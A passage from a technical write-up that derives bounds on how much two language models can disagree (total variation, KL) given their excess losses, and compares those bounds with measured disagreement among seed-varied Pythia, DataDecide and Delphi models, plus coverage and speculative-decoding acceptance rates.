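Say that 80% of contexts are easy, with an average combined excess of 0.01 nats, and 20% are hard, with 0.46. The overall mean is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.1 nats, as before. The limits for the two groups are 0.100 and 0.607, so

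average TV ≤ 0.8 × 0.100 + 0.2 × 0.607 = 0.20,

about a third lower than 0.31. Now suppose that half of the hard contexts turn out to average 0.12 nats and the other half 0.80. Splitting them lowers the limit only a little further, to 0.19. A split helps to the extent that it separates high excess from low. Grouping contexts by the first letter of the document, for example, would probably achieve nothing.

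Groups can also help by showing which model has the excess. Suppose q1 has an excess of 0.1 nats in half of the contexts and none in the rest, and q2 has the reverse. The combined excess is 0.1 everywhere, so the direct bound is 0.31 with or without groups. But in each context, one of the two models matches the true distribution exactly, so Pinsker's inequality limits the TV between them to √(0.1/2) = 0.22.

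An evaluator has to choose the groups by context alone, not by the token that came next. For example, on occurrences of "The cat sat on the" where the next token was "mat", the toy model q1 has a loss of 0.511 nats and a perfect model has 0.693. The "excess" would be −0.182 nats, although the KL divergence in that context is 0.047. The identity between excess loss and KL divergence requires next tokens in their true proportions, and this selection keeps only "mat". Fehlauer and colleagues do group by the next token, but they compute the divergence from the two models' full distributions, which avoids this problem.

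The harder problem is that each group has its own unknown floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a stronger model to get estimates for single contexts. Averaging these within each group would estimate the bound but not guarantee it.

We can get a guaranteed limit by taking every group's floor to be zero and counting the whole loss as excess. For the text as a whole this is nearly useless, since it shows only that two models with the largest Delphi model's loss have an average TV of at most 0.994. Splitting the contexts into groups can lower the limit. Suppose each model's loss averages 0.1 nats on an easy half of the contexts and 4.3 on the other half. The limit is then 0.43 for the easy half and almost 1 for the hard half, or 0.71 overall. The overall limit is lower because very predictable contexts leave little room for excess, whatever their floor is. The losses in this example are invented,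 but an evaluator could measure the real group averages, and the resulting limit would be as certain as those losses, apart from sampling error.

### What remains open about single contexts

The average excess loss doesn't determine how much two models disagree in a particular context. If a context makes up a share w of the text, an overall combined excess of 0.1 nats allows a combined excess of up to 0.1/w in that context. For a context that occurs once in a million tokens, that is 100,000 nats, so the models could disagree completely there with almost no effect on either loss. The average only limits how common such contexts can be, by Markov's inequality.

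The average also depends on the text. In the example with easy and hard contexts, the limit of 0.20 assumes that four contexts in five are easy. If all the contexts are hard, the limit for the same two models is 0.61. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material, including chess games and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text. A limit for chess games must therefore be calculated from the models' excess losses on chess games rather than on web pages.

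## How many contexts can carry a large disagreement

If two models have a combined excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, they can have a TV of 0.9 or more in at most 6.0% of contexts. This holds for any text and any pair of models. It follows from Markov's inequality and the minimum excess loss that a disagreement of a given size requires.

### Markov's inequality

If 20 people have £10 each on average, they have £200 in total, so at most two of them can have £100 or more. This assumes only that nobody has a negative amount.

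In general, let X be a quantity that is never negative, let μ be its average, and let w be the share of cases in which X is at least t. Those cases contribute at least w × t to the average, and the other cases can't pull it down. So w × t ≤ μ, which gives

w ≤ μ/t.

KL(p||q) is never negative, and its average over contexts is the model's excess loss, ε. It can therefore be t or more in at most ε/t of contexts. If the excess loss is 0.05 nats, for example, KL(p||q) can be 0.5 nats or more in at most 10% of contexts, and 1 nat or more in at most 5%. Both the average and these percentages weight each context by how often it occurs.

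No bound that uses only the average can be tighter. Suppose that in 5% of contexts two tokens each have probability 0.5, but a model gives them probabilities of about 0.965 and 0.035, a divergence of one nat. If the model is exactly right everywhere else, its excess loss is 0.05 nats, and the share of contexts with a divergence of one nat is exactly the 5% that the inequality allows. The same construction reaches the limit for any other t above ε, with the model's two probabilities set so that the divergence is t in a share ε/t of contexts.

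With Pinsker's inequality, we can also count the contexts in which a model is far from the truth in TV. A TV of d requires a divergence of at least 2d², so the same model can be at a TV of 0.5 or more from p in at most 10% of contexts. For larger distances, Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, quotes a better inequality from Vajda:

KL(p||q) ≥ ln[(1 + d)/(1 − d)] − 2d/(1 + d).

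At a total variation distance of 0.9, this bound requires 2.00 nats, compared with 1.62 from Pinsker's inequality. This lowers the maximum share of contexts that can have a disagreement that large from 3.1% to 2.5%.

### The smallest excess that a disagreement requires

For two models, the direct bound gives the largest TV possible in a context with combined excess s, namely √(1 − exp(−s)). Solving for s gives the smallest combined excess that allows a TV of at least d:

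s ≥ ln[1/(1 − d²)].

The average of s is ε1 + ε2, so by Markov's inequality

share of contexts with TV at least d ≤ (ε1 + ε2)/ln[1/(1 − d²)].

| TV of at least | Smallest combined excess, nats | Largest share if ε1 + ε2 = 0.1 | Largest share if ε1 + ε2 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.094 | no limit | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 34.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.673 | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.661 | 6.0% | 0.6% |
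| 0.99 | 3.917 | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The first row has no limit at 0.1 nats because a TV of 0.3 requires only 0.094 nats, so the models could disagree that much in every context.

The mirror pair also reaches these limits. Suppose two models form a mirror pair with δ = 0.45 in 6.0% of contexts, where one gives two equally likely tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other gives them 0.05 and 0.95. If both models match the truth everywhere else, their excess losses sum to 0.1 nats. So no formula that uses only this sum can lower the limit.

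Knowing each excess separately helps when one model is much better than the other. Applying the triangle bound within the contexts where the models disagree gives a second limit on the share, (√ε1 + √ε2)²/(2d²). If one model has all 0.1 nats of the excess, this limit is 20% at a TV of 0.5, well below the 34.8% from the first formula. If the models have 0.05 nats each, it is 40%, so the first formula gives the tighter limit.

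The largest possible share of contexts with a large TV falls in proportion to the excess loss, whereas the limit on average TV falls only as the square root of the excess loss. With the exponent that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to the Delphi family, halving the largest possible share of contexts with a TV of 0.9 takes about 9 times as many parameters, compared with 84 times as many to halve the limit on average TV.

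For current Delphi models the limits are still high. The largest has an estimated excess of 0.63 nats, so two such models have a combined excess of 1.26 nats, which allows a TV of at least 0.9 in up to 76% of contexts and at least 0.99 in up to 32%. At the top of the plausible range, 0.92 nats each, there is no limit on how many contexts can have a TV of 0.9. The estimate based on doubling the model's size was lower, at about 0.25 nats for the average of −2 ln BC. Applying Markov's inequality to that average gives limits of 15% of contexts at a TV of 0.9 and 6% at 0.99.

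The same count applies when the models have different top tokens. If one model's top token leads by at least 0.9 in probability and the other model has a different top token, the TV is at least 0.45, which requires at least 0.226 nats of combined excess in that context. With a combined excess of 0.01 nats on average, this can happen in at most 4.4% of contexts.

### Why the order of the steps matters

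We could also bound the average TV first and then apply Markov's inequality to it. With a combined excess of 0.1 nats, the average TV is at most 0.3085, so the share of contexts with a TV of 0.5 or more is at most 0.3085/0.5 = 61.7%. This bound is valid but much weaker than the 34.8% from applying Markov's inequality to the excess loss.

The limit of 61.7% combines two worst cases that can't occur together. An average TV of 0.308 requires the excess to be the same in every context (the equality case of Jensen's inequality), so the TV is 0.308 everywhere and never reaches 0.5. The worst case for Markov's inequality is a TV of exactly 0.5 in 61.7% of contexts and zero in the rest. That would require an average excess of 0.617 × 0.288 = 0.18 nats, nearly twice the models' actual excess.

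The gap between the two methods widens for larger disagreements. At a TV of 0.9, starting from average TV gives a limit of 34.3% of contexts, while applying Markov's inequality to the excess gives 6.0%. At 0.99, the limits are 31.2% and 2.6%. Starting from average TV can never give a limit below 30.8%, even for total disagreement, because it doesn't account for how steeply the required excess rises as TV approaches 1. Applying Markov's inequality to the excess never gives a looser limit, because the excess required per unit of TV increases with TV.

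Bounding each model separately also gives a looser result than necessary. If the models are 0.5 apart in TV, at least one must be 0.25 or more from the true distribution. When each model has an excess cross-entropy of 0.05 nats, Pinsker's and Markov's inequalities limit this to at most 40% of contexts per model, and adding the two gives a bound of 80%.

### Rare kinds of context

The count doesn't show which contexts the models disagree in. If a text consists of 1,000 equally common kinds of context and the combined excess is 0.1 nats, at most 60 kinds can have a TV of 0.9 or more throughout, but any particular kind could be one of them.

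As with a single context, all of the excess could be in one kind of text. If that kind makes up a share π of the whole, its average excess can be as high as (ε1 + ε2)/π. Suppose chess games make up 2% of a text and the combined excess is again 0.1 nats. The average excess within the chess games could then be as high as 5 nats, which allows an average TV of up to 0.997. For a kind that makes up half the text, the average excess is at most 0.2 nats and the average TV at most 0.43.

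In this example, the models could disagree by a TV of 0.9 in every context of any kind that makes up less than 6.0% of the text. When a kind's share of the text is much smaller than the excess loss in nats, the bound puts almost no limit on disagreement there. To guarantee a combined excess of at most 0.1 nats in a kind that makes up 1% of the text, the overall excess would have to be below 0.001 nats.

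Training also puts little pressure on a model to predict rare kinds of text well. Improving its predictions by one nat on material that makes up 0.1% of the text lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats. The excess on a rare kind may therefore not be close to the average.

### When the text changes

Developers measure loss on one body of text, and people then use the models on another. The bound carries over if, for some modest C, no context is more than C times as common in the new text as in the old. Each context's contribution to the average excess then grows at most C-fold, so the average does too. The share of contexts with a given disagreement also grows at most C-fold.

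For example, suppose two models have a combined excess of 0.1 nats on a text that is 80% news and 20% computer code. The new text is 40% news and 60% code, with the same mixture of contexts within each type. Code is three times as common, so C is 3 and the combined excess is at most 0.3 nats. The limit on average TV rises from 0.31 to 0.51, and the limit on the share of contexts with a TV of 0.9 rises from 6.0% to 18%. If the models have a combined excess of 0.5 nats on code and none on news, their combined excess on the new text is exactly 0.3 nats.

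This also requires the true next-token distribution in each context to stay the same. If programmers and journalists would continue the same words differently, and nothing in the context shows who is writing, then p changes and the old excess loss no longer applies.

Without a finite C, excess on the old text does not bound disagreement on the new text. Suppose a context never occurs in the old text, and one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 in that context while the other gives "no" a probability of 1. Neither prediction affects the loss on the old text, so both models could have zero excess. If the new text consists only of that context, the TV between the models is 1.

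Such contexts can consist entirely of familiar words. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". The word may be common in the training text, for instance in discussions of code, without ever occurring as an instruction to draft a reply. They point out that when an instruction has zero probability in the training text for the intended task, the training distribution doesn't determine the right prediction. They prove that a model can still recover the task from enough worked examples in its prompt. The proof assumes a particular way of extending predictions to the new instruction and a small error between that extension and the actual model, and low loss on the training text guarantees neither assumption.

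The limit on the share of contexts with a given disagreement can be adjusted to allow for a few new contexts. Let r be the share of the new text made up of contexts that are more than C times as common as before, including entirely new ones. Among the other contexts, the share with a given disagreement grows at most C-fold, so the new total share is at most C times the old limit plus r. If 2% of the text in the news-and-code example came from contexts more than 3 times as common as before, the share with a TV of 0.9 could be at most 18% + 2% = 20%. The average excess can't be bounded this way, because it could be arbitrarily large in that 2%.

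Text that a model writes itself is a harder case, because C can grow exponentially with length. If a model gives a token twice its true probability, contexts containing that token become twice as common. Ten such tokens in a row make the resulting context 1,024 times as common.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how far a model's generated text can drift from the text it learned from. For sequences of T words, their worst-case bound on the drift in entropy is already useless when the excess loss is about 1/T nats per word. They also measured the drift in OpenAI's GPT-2. The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 23.7 words on its test text and 61.2 words on text it had generated, an increase from 3.17 to 4.11 nats per word.

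### What would tighten the count

More information about how the excess varies between contexts can lower the limits. If the combined excess has average μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of contexts with an excess of at least t, for any t above μ, to

σ²/[σ² + (t − μ)²].

If μ and σ are both 0.1 nats, Cantelli's inequality lowers Markov's limit from 34.8% to 22% at a TV of 0.5, and from 6.0% to 0.4% at a TV of 0.9. But if σ is 0.5 nats, Cantelli's limit at a TV of 0.9 is 9.3%, which is worse than Markov's. Cantelli's inequality helps only when σ² is below μ(t − μ), which at a TV of 0.9 means a σ below about 0.4 nats. The excess of real models probably varies a lot between contexts, so σ may well be too large. Calculating σ would also require the excess in each context, and therefore p. The variation in the loss can't be used instead, because much of it comes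 from differences in how predictable the contexts are.

Capping the divergence in each context can rule out the largest disagreements without lowering the limit on how often smaller ones occur. If the combined excess never exceeds 1.5 nats, the TV can't exceed 0.88, so the share of contexts with a TV of at least 0.9 is zero instead of up to 6.0%. The limit for a TV of at least 0.5 is still 34.8%, because the pair of models that reaches it has a combined excess of at most 0.288 nats in any context.

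A developer can cap a model's loss on every token by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into its predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a uniform share of 0.1%, every token gets a probability of at least 0.00000002, so its loss can't exceed about 17.7 nats. The average loss rises by at most about 0.001 nats. Braverman and colleagues use a version of this that mixes in the uniform distribution over whole sequences. A cap of 17.7 nats on each model's loss is still far too high to rule out almost total disagreement in a context.

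The most useful extra information is a direct count of how often the TV exceeds 0.9, which anyone with both models can make on a sample of contexts. If the count is zero in 1,000 independently chosen contexts, the true share of such contexts is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the text the sample came from, and the sample can easily miss rare kinds of context.

### Coverage

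*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a slightly different quantity, how often a model gives far too little probability to what actually comes next. It defines the coverage profile at N as the probability that an outcome drawn from the true distribution has a true probability at least N times the model's, so lower is better. The paper applies this definition to whole responses to a prompt, but it works equally well for single tokens.

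Excess loss is the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens that occur, and the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is very large. The coverage profile can exceed ε/ln N. Markov's inequality would rule this out if it applied directly, but it requires nonnegative values, and ln(p/q) is negative whenever the model overrates a token. In the earlier example of a token with true probability 0.01 and model probability 0.001, the divergence is 0.0141 nats. Dividing by ln 10 gives a bound of 0.6%, but the token occurs 1% of the time.

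To repair the argument, write u for p/q and replace ln u with ln u − 1 + 1/u. The added terms average to zero when the model gives no probability to impossible tokens, and in general they can't raise the average above the KL divergence. The new quantity is never negative, and it increases with u once u is above 1. Markov's inequality then gives the bound that Chen and colleagues prove:

coverage profile at N ≤ ε/(ln N − 1 + 1/N).

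For the example, the bound gives 1.003%, almost exactly the true value. A model with an excess of 0.05 nats can assign probabilities that are too low by a factor of 10 or more to at most 3.6% of tokens, and by a factor of 1,000 or more to at most 0.8%.

Good coverage doesn't imply that two models agree. In the pair that reached the 6.0% limit, each model gives both tokens at least a tenth of their true probability, yet the TV between the two models is 0.9 in those contexts. Coverage matters more for a developer who samples many responses and keeps the best, because a response with a tenth of its true probability will still turn up in enough samples.

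Chen and colleagues also show that coverage can get worse as loss falls. They trained a small model to find paths through graphs, where 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule. The model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. Late in training, its KL divergence kept falling while its coverage of the rarer kind got worse.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model gives each rule a probability of one half, its average loss is 0.693 nats. If it gives 0.9 to the common rule and 0.1 to the other, its loss falls to 0.325, but on the tenth of graphs that follow the other rule, it gives the right answer only a tenth of the probability it should. With eight attempts at each graph, the first model finds the right path 99.6% of the time and the second only 95.7%. As in the earlier problem of rare kinds, the excess loss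 falls on a rare kind of context, but here training moves it there.

The other main finding, which is more encouraging, is that the share of responses a model badly underrates need not grow with the KL divergence. The KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens, so the limit from Markov's inequality becomes useless as responses get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, a response of 200 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats, and the bound allows the model to underrate every response by a factor of 1,000. In a second experiment with graphs of 8, 16 and 24 layers, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the share of responses that the model underrated by a factor of 16 or more was about the same for all three. A small class of hard graphs produced most of the divergence. A hard graph with more layers adds more to the divergence, but it still counts only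 once in the coverage profile.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *The Coverage Principle*, illustrate the reason with a biased coin. If heads never comes up in the training sample, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But if the sample was 1,000 tosses, the true probability of heads is almost certainly below about 0.3%, and so is the share of outcomes that the model badly underrates. They prove a general version for models that maximise the probability of the training data. Its bound on the coverage profile can be small even when the KL divergence is very large. The theorem assumes that the model could represent the true distribution exactly, which is probably not the case for real language models.

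The size of the tail also matters for later training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which supervised training first raised or lowered a model's probability of producing a target string, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only that string. Models that were almost certain not to produce the string when reinforcement learning began never learned it, because they had almost no chance of receiving a reward.

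Coverage depends on p, so nobody can measure it directly on real text, but comparing two models can reveal part of it. The ratio q1/p averages at most 1 over tokens drawn from p, so by Markov's inequality, q1 can give at most 2% of those tokens 50 or more times their true probability. Suppose that, on fresh text, q1 gives 5% of tokens at least 100 times as much probability as q2 does. Then at least 3% of all tokens are in this group and get less than 50 times their true probability from q1, so q2 must give them less than half their true probability. Apart from sampling error, this is a proof, and it doesn't require an estimate of the floor.

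Chen and colleagues use counts like this to choose between versions of a model saved during training. For each candidate, they find the rival that most often gives the actual outcomes at least N times as much probability as the candidate does, then select the candidate with the lowest such count. In the experiment with two kinds of graph, this method selected versions that succeeded more often over several attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

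## Measured disagreement between trained models, set against what their losses allow

Two of the largest Delphi models differ only in the random seed used in training. Their losses allow an average TV of 0.82 between them, but comparing their actual predictions shows that it is at most about 0.28. The gap is so wide because most of their excess loss comes from errors that both models make, which raise both losses without making the models disagree.

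### From a group's spread to the disagreement of a pair

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement within groups of existing models that had the same size and training text but different seeds, which determine random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the text. The Pythia groups had six to ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 405 million parameters. The DataDecide groups had three models each, from 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters, with one series trained on C4 and another on Dolma, a mixture of web text, books and code. The Delphi groups had three models at each of eleven sizes, from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters. Every model predicted the same recent web pages used to estimate the floor.

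For each group, they subtracted the geometric pool's loss from the members' average loss. They call the difference the spread, and they could measure it without knowing the floor. For two models, the spread is the average of −ln BC, which is half the disagreement term in the pool identity.

A larger group has a larger spread even if its members are no further apart. When predictions are close, the expected spread of S models is (S − 1)/S times that of an unlimited group, so a pair has half the unlimited group's spread and a group of three has two thirds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply the spread by S/(S − 1). For a pair, this doubles −ln BC to −2 ln BC, whose average cannot exceed ε1 + ε2. The corrected spread of any group thus estimates the disagreement between two of its members.

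The correction is only approximate for groups of three or more, but Hölder's inequality gives a guaranteed limit. For three models, the sum of (q1·q2·q3)^(1/3) over all tokens is at most the geometric mean of the three pairs' Bhattacharyya coefficients (BC). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the uncorrected spread is at least the average of −ln BC over the pairs, so the average disagreement over the pairs is at most twice the uncorrected spread.

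### Two of the largest Delphi models

The three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters have an average loss of 0.44627 nats per byte, and their pool has a loss of 0.43545. The spread between these losses is 0.0108, or 0.01622 after the correction. At 4.92 bytes per token, the corrected spread is a disagreement of about 0.080 nats per token between two of the models.

To calculate how much disagreement the losses allow, we can use the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 0.33373 nats per byte, as the floor. Apart from sampling error, the true floor can't be higher, so this choice gives the tightest possible loss-based bounds. Each Delphi model then has an excess loss of 0.1125 nats per byte, or 0.55 nats per token.

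| Basis of the limit | Largest average disagreement (−2 ln BC), nats per token | Largest average TV |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, triangle bound | not used | none (formula gives 1.05) |
| Losses, direct bound | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Estimated gain from doubling the size | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Twice the uncorrected spread | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Corrected spread | 0.080 | 0.28 |

With the best-fitting floor of 0.31727, the direct bound would be 0.85. The last two rows do not depend on the floor at all.

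The estimate from doubling was not guaranteed, because it assumed that a pair's pool would do no better than the best model of twice the size. That assumption appears to hold here, since the pool of two models would have a loss of about 0.438 nats per byte and the fitted curve gives 0.421 for a Delphi model of twice the size. The estimate was still about three times the measured disagreement.

The spread also gives a much lower limit on how many contexts can have a large disagreement. By Markov's inequality, an average disagreement of 0.080 nats allows a TV of 0.9 or more in at most 4.8% of contexts, compared with 67% from the losses alone.

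Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that the corrected spread is 14.4% of the excess loss in this group, which is the share of a model's excess that pooling an unlimited number of seeds would remove. The limit on a pair's disagreement is the combined excess of both models, 0.225 nats per byte. The pair's disagreement of 0.01622 nats per byte is 7.2% of that limit, half the published percentage. The other 93% of the combined excess is shared error, which would remain after pooling the two models. A lower floor reduces the pair's share to 6.3% with the best-fitting floor and 4.4% with the lowest plausible one.

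### Why disagreement falls slowly with size

The models in the other groups also disagree by only a small part of what their losses allow. The table lists the smallest and largest model in each series. Losses and spreads are in nats per byte, and the last column uses the floor of 0.33373.

| Family | Parameters | Average loss | Corrected spread | Pair's share of allowed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
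| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.0471 | 4.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.0297 | 5.9% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 7 million | 1.064 | 0.0384 | 2.6% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.0208 | 5.9% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million | 0.617 | 0.0268 | 4.7% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 1.28 billion | 0.505 | 0.0198 | 5.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.0309 | 4.7% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.0162 | 7.2% |

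Disagreement falls slowly as models get larger. The corrected spread falls with the number of parameters, N, as N^−0.138 for Pythia, N^−0.152 and N^−0.162 for the two DataDecide series, and N^−0.200 for Delphi. Halving the disagreement between two Delphi models would take 32 times as many parameters.

The error that would remain after pooling an unlimited group of models falls faster, with exponents between 0.24 and 0.33. A Delphi model needs only about 8 times as many parameters to halve it. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the excess loss, and the bound from loss becomes tighter as models grow. This trend would reverse only if the floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, and the lowest plausible estimate is 0.26.

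The pool identity also limits how long such trends can continue. If the total excess and the spread both followed their fitted power laws indefinitely, the disagreement would eventually exceed the combined excess, which is impossible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also avoided this problem by fitting separate power laws to the spread and the shared error. Both descriptions fit the existing models about equally well.

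The nearest evidence on how much models from separate projects disagree is a comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size, which differ in training data and methods but come from the same developer. Their disagreement falls as N^−0.118. At 14.8 billion parameters, the fitted law gives 0.021 nats per byte, which allows an average TV of at most 0.31. This disagreement is about 1.45 times what the Delphi law gives for different seeds at that size, which is surprisingly close because changing the seed is a milder difference.

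A shared training history makes much more difference. In experiments with small byte-level models, pairs of runs that separated later ended with less spread. According to the law fitted to these results, two runs that share the first half of their training have about 63% less spread than two independent runs, and two that share the first nine tenths have about 82% less. Changing both the initial parameters and the order of the training text produced only about 4% more spread than changing the initial parameters alone.

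Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether models can disagree more without getting worse. They trained a second branch of a small model with a reward for disagreeing with the first. At the strongest setting, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former value, but the two models' average loss also rose, by 93% to 106% of the added spread. This follows from the identity that the average loss equals the pool's loss plus the spread. The pool's loss barely moved, so the average loss had to rise by about as much as the spread.

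Disagreement is a small part of the excess, but it helps to identify the contexts where the rest occurs. The excess in a single context can be estimated by using a larger model's predictions in place of the truth. Among the largest Delphi models, the spread in a context explained 35% of the variation in this estimate, while the entropy of one model's predictions explained 12%.

### What the losses of the strongest models allow

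Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.340 nats per byte on the recent web pages. With the best-fitting floor and Delphi's ratio of bytes to tokens, its excess is about 0.11 nats per token. Two models with that loss could have an average TV as high as 0.45. On the educational web text used for the byte-level models, where the context is at most 512 bytes, the excess is about 0.15 nats per token and the limit is 0.51.

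Both limits are uncertain because the excess is so small. For the recent web pages, the limit ranges from 0.25 to 0.74 across plausible values of the floor. So even for one of the best open models, the loss is consistent with a difference of tens of percentage points in the average context.

The actual disagreement is probably smaller. At a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi-K2-Base, the Delphi law would give 0.006 nats per byte and the Qwen law 0.013. These values limit the average TV to 0.17 and 0.25, respectively. Both are long extrapolations, about a hundredfold for Delphi and nearly seventyfold for Qwen.

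If the floor were 0.33373, two models with Kimi-K2-Base's loss could disagree by at most 0.0130 nats per byte. The Qwen law predicts a disagreement of 0.0128, so the models would share almost no error. That seems very unlikely, since smaller models share more than 90% of theirs. Either the floor is below 0.33373 or disagreement falls faster at large sizes than the Qwen law predicts.

### Models that grow apart while their losses fall

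Fehlauer and colleagues found that the KL divergence between models trained with different seeds goes through four phases during training, rather than falling steadily. They compared Pythia models with five different seeds, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, at points throughout training. They averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained.

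| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens | Barely changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, with little regard to context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Increasingly, what the context suggests | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Better use of context | Falls slowly, or hardly at all in the smallest models |

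The models' losses fell throughout training, including in the third phase, when the models were diverging. The smallest models finished training about as far from each other as they had started.

The bound allows this because it is only an upper limit, so disagreement need not fall when the loss does. After 256 steps both models have a high loss because they ignore most of the context, but they ignore it in the same way, so nearly all of their excess loss is shared error. As they learn to use context, they remove much of that shared error, but each model learns somewhat different things first, so part of the remaining excess loss is disagreement.

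Two models can both improve and still come to disagree more, as a context with two possible tokens shows. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and both models begin by giving each token 0.5. Their combined excess is 0.736 nats, which allows a TV of up to 0.72, but the actual TV is zero. Later, one model gives the more likely token 0.8 and the other gives it 0.95. The combined excess has fallen to 0.057 nats and the limit on TV to 0.24, while the actual TV has risen to 0.15.

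Fehlauer and colleagues also couldn't have found a contradiction, because they measured the KL divergence between models, which low losses don't limit even when they limit TV.

The slow reconvergence began at about the same time as the models got better at using earlier context, which researchers associate with induction heads. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it then will follow again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two changes coincide.

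By the end of training, the models agreed least on rare tokens and content words, and they disagreed more on the rarest tokens than they had before training. Among verbs, they diverged more on participles such as "going" and "gone" than on base and past-tense forms. In the sample of individual tokens from ordinary prose, divergence ranged from 0.013 for "ptions", which nearly completes a word already begun, to 2.87 for the fragment "LEY", and the middle of the range was about 0.41. The models agreed closely on tokens they could predict almost with certainty, but divergence was much the same for all tokens with about one bit of surprise or more.

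### A second estimate from the likelihood of whole texts

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the KL divergence between models without using their full distributions. They computed the log-probability that each model gives to 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes. For each pair of models, they took the difference in log-probability on each passage and computed the variance of these differences across passages. Their estimate of the KL divergence per byte is half this variance divided by the average passage length.

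For Pythia models with 410 million parameters and different seeds, they estimated a KL divergence of about 0.11 to 0.12 bits per byte from whole passages. We can check this against the spread, because when two distributions are close, KL is about ½ Σ d²/p and our disagreement measure, −2 ln BC, is about half that, ¼ Σ d²/p. The corrected spread of the Pythia group with 405 million parameters is 0.0297 nats per byte, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.059 nats, or 0.086 bits, per byte. Their estimate is 30% to 40% higher, which is good agreement given that the two methods were applied to different text and partly different sets of seeds.

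Kishino and colleagues found much larger divergences between Pythia models of different sizes, from 0.15 bits per byte between the 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameter models to 1.7 between the 410 million and 6.9 billion parameter models. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the models' losses. If the predictions were close, a KL divergence of 1.7 bits per byte would mean a disagreement of about 0.85. But on recent web text, models of these two sizes have a combined excess of only about 0.65 bits, using the best-fitting floor. The two figures come from different texts, and the approximation for close distributions may fail here, but Kishino and colleagues' method probably also inflates the divergence.

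The inflation would come from differences between passages. Suppose the larger model's advantage over the smaller one varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per byte, perhaps because some passages contain code or memorised text. Over 972 bytes, the standard deviation is about 49 nats. Half the variance is 1,180 nats, or 1.75 bits per byte, which is as large as the entire reported divergence. Two models of the same size trained from different seeds should have similar strengths and weaknesses, so their estimate would be inflated much less.

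The results for quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, support the same conclusion. Kishino and colleagues report a median divergence of 0.49 bits per byte between models and their 4-bit versions, or about 1.5 nats per token at 4.5 bytes per token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports a median of 0.108 nats for simple 4-bit rounding, computed token by token from the models' most probable tokens. The models, texts and rounding methods differ, but those differences alone can't easily explain a gap of more than tenfold.

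Comparing the two models' distributions in each context is safer than relying on the tokens that occurred. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the simplest sampling estimate varies so much that it can even be negative, and proposes another unbiased estimate whose variance is never higher.

### Acceptance rates in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding measures TV in practice, because the larger target model accepts a drafted token with probability 1 − TV. If it accepts 80% of drafted tokens, the average TV in those contexts is 0.2. However, the raw acceptance rate does not always give the average TV over the text.

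Engineers use two acceptance rules, and only the standard one, rejection sampling, gives an acceptance rate that measures the distance between the models. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes a simpler rule under which the drafter proposes its most probable token and the target accepts it with the probability that the target gives that token. In the toy context, q1 would propose "mat" and q2 would accept it 50% of the time, compared with an acceptance rate of 90% under the standard rule. If q2 drafted for itself, the rate under the simpler rule would still be 50%, even though the TV would be zero.

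Acceptance rates also depend on the token's position in the draft. A drafter usually proposes several tokens in a row, and the target discards everything after the first rejection. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026), which analyses about 39 million drafted sequences, notes that the target reaches later positions mostly on easy tokens. For example, if half of all passages are easy, with a TV of 0.02 at every token, and half are hard, with a TV of 0.4, the target accepts 79% of first tokens, 84% of the second tokens it reaches and 88% of the third, even though the TV within each passage stays the same. The study corrects for this by comparing acceptance rates among tokens for which the target is about equally uncertain.

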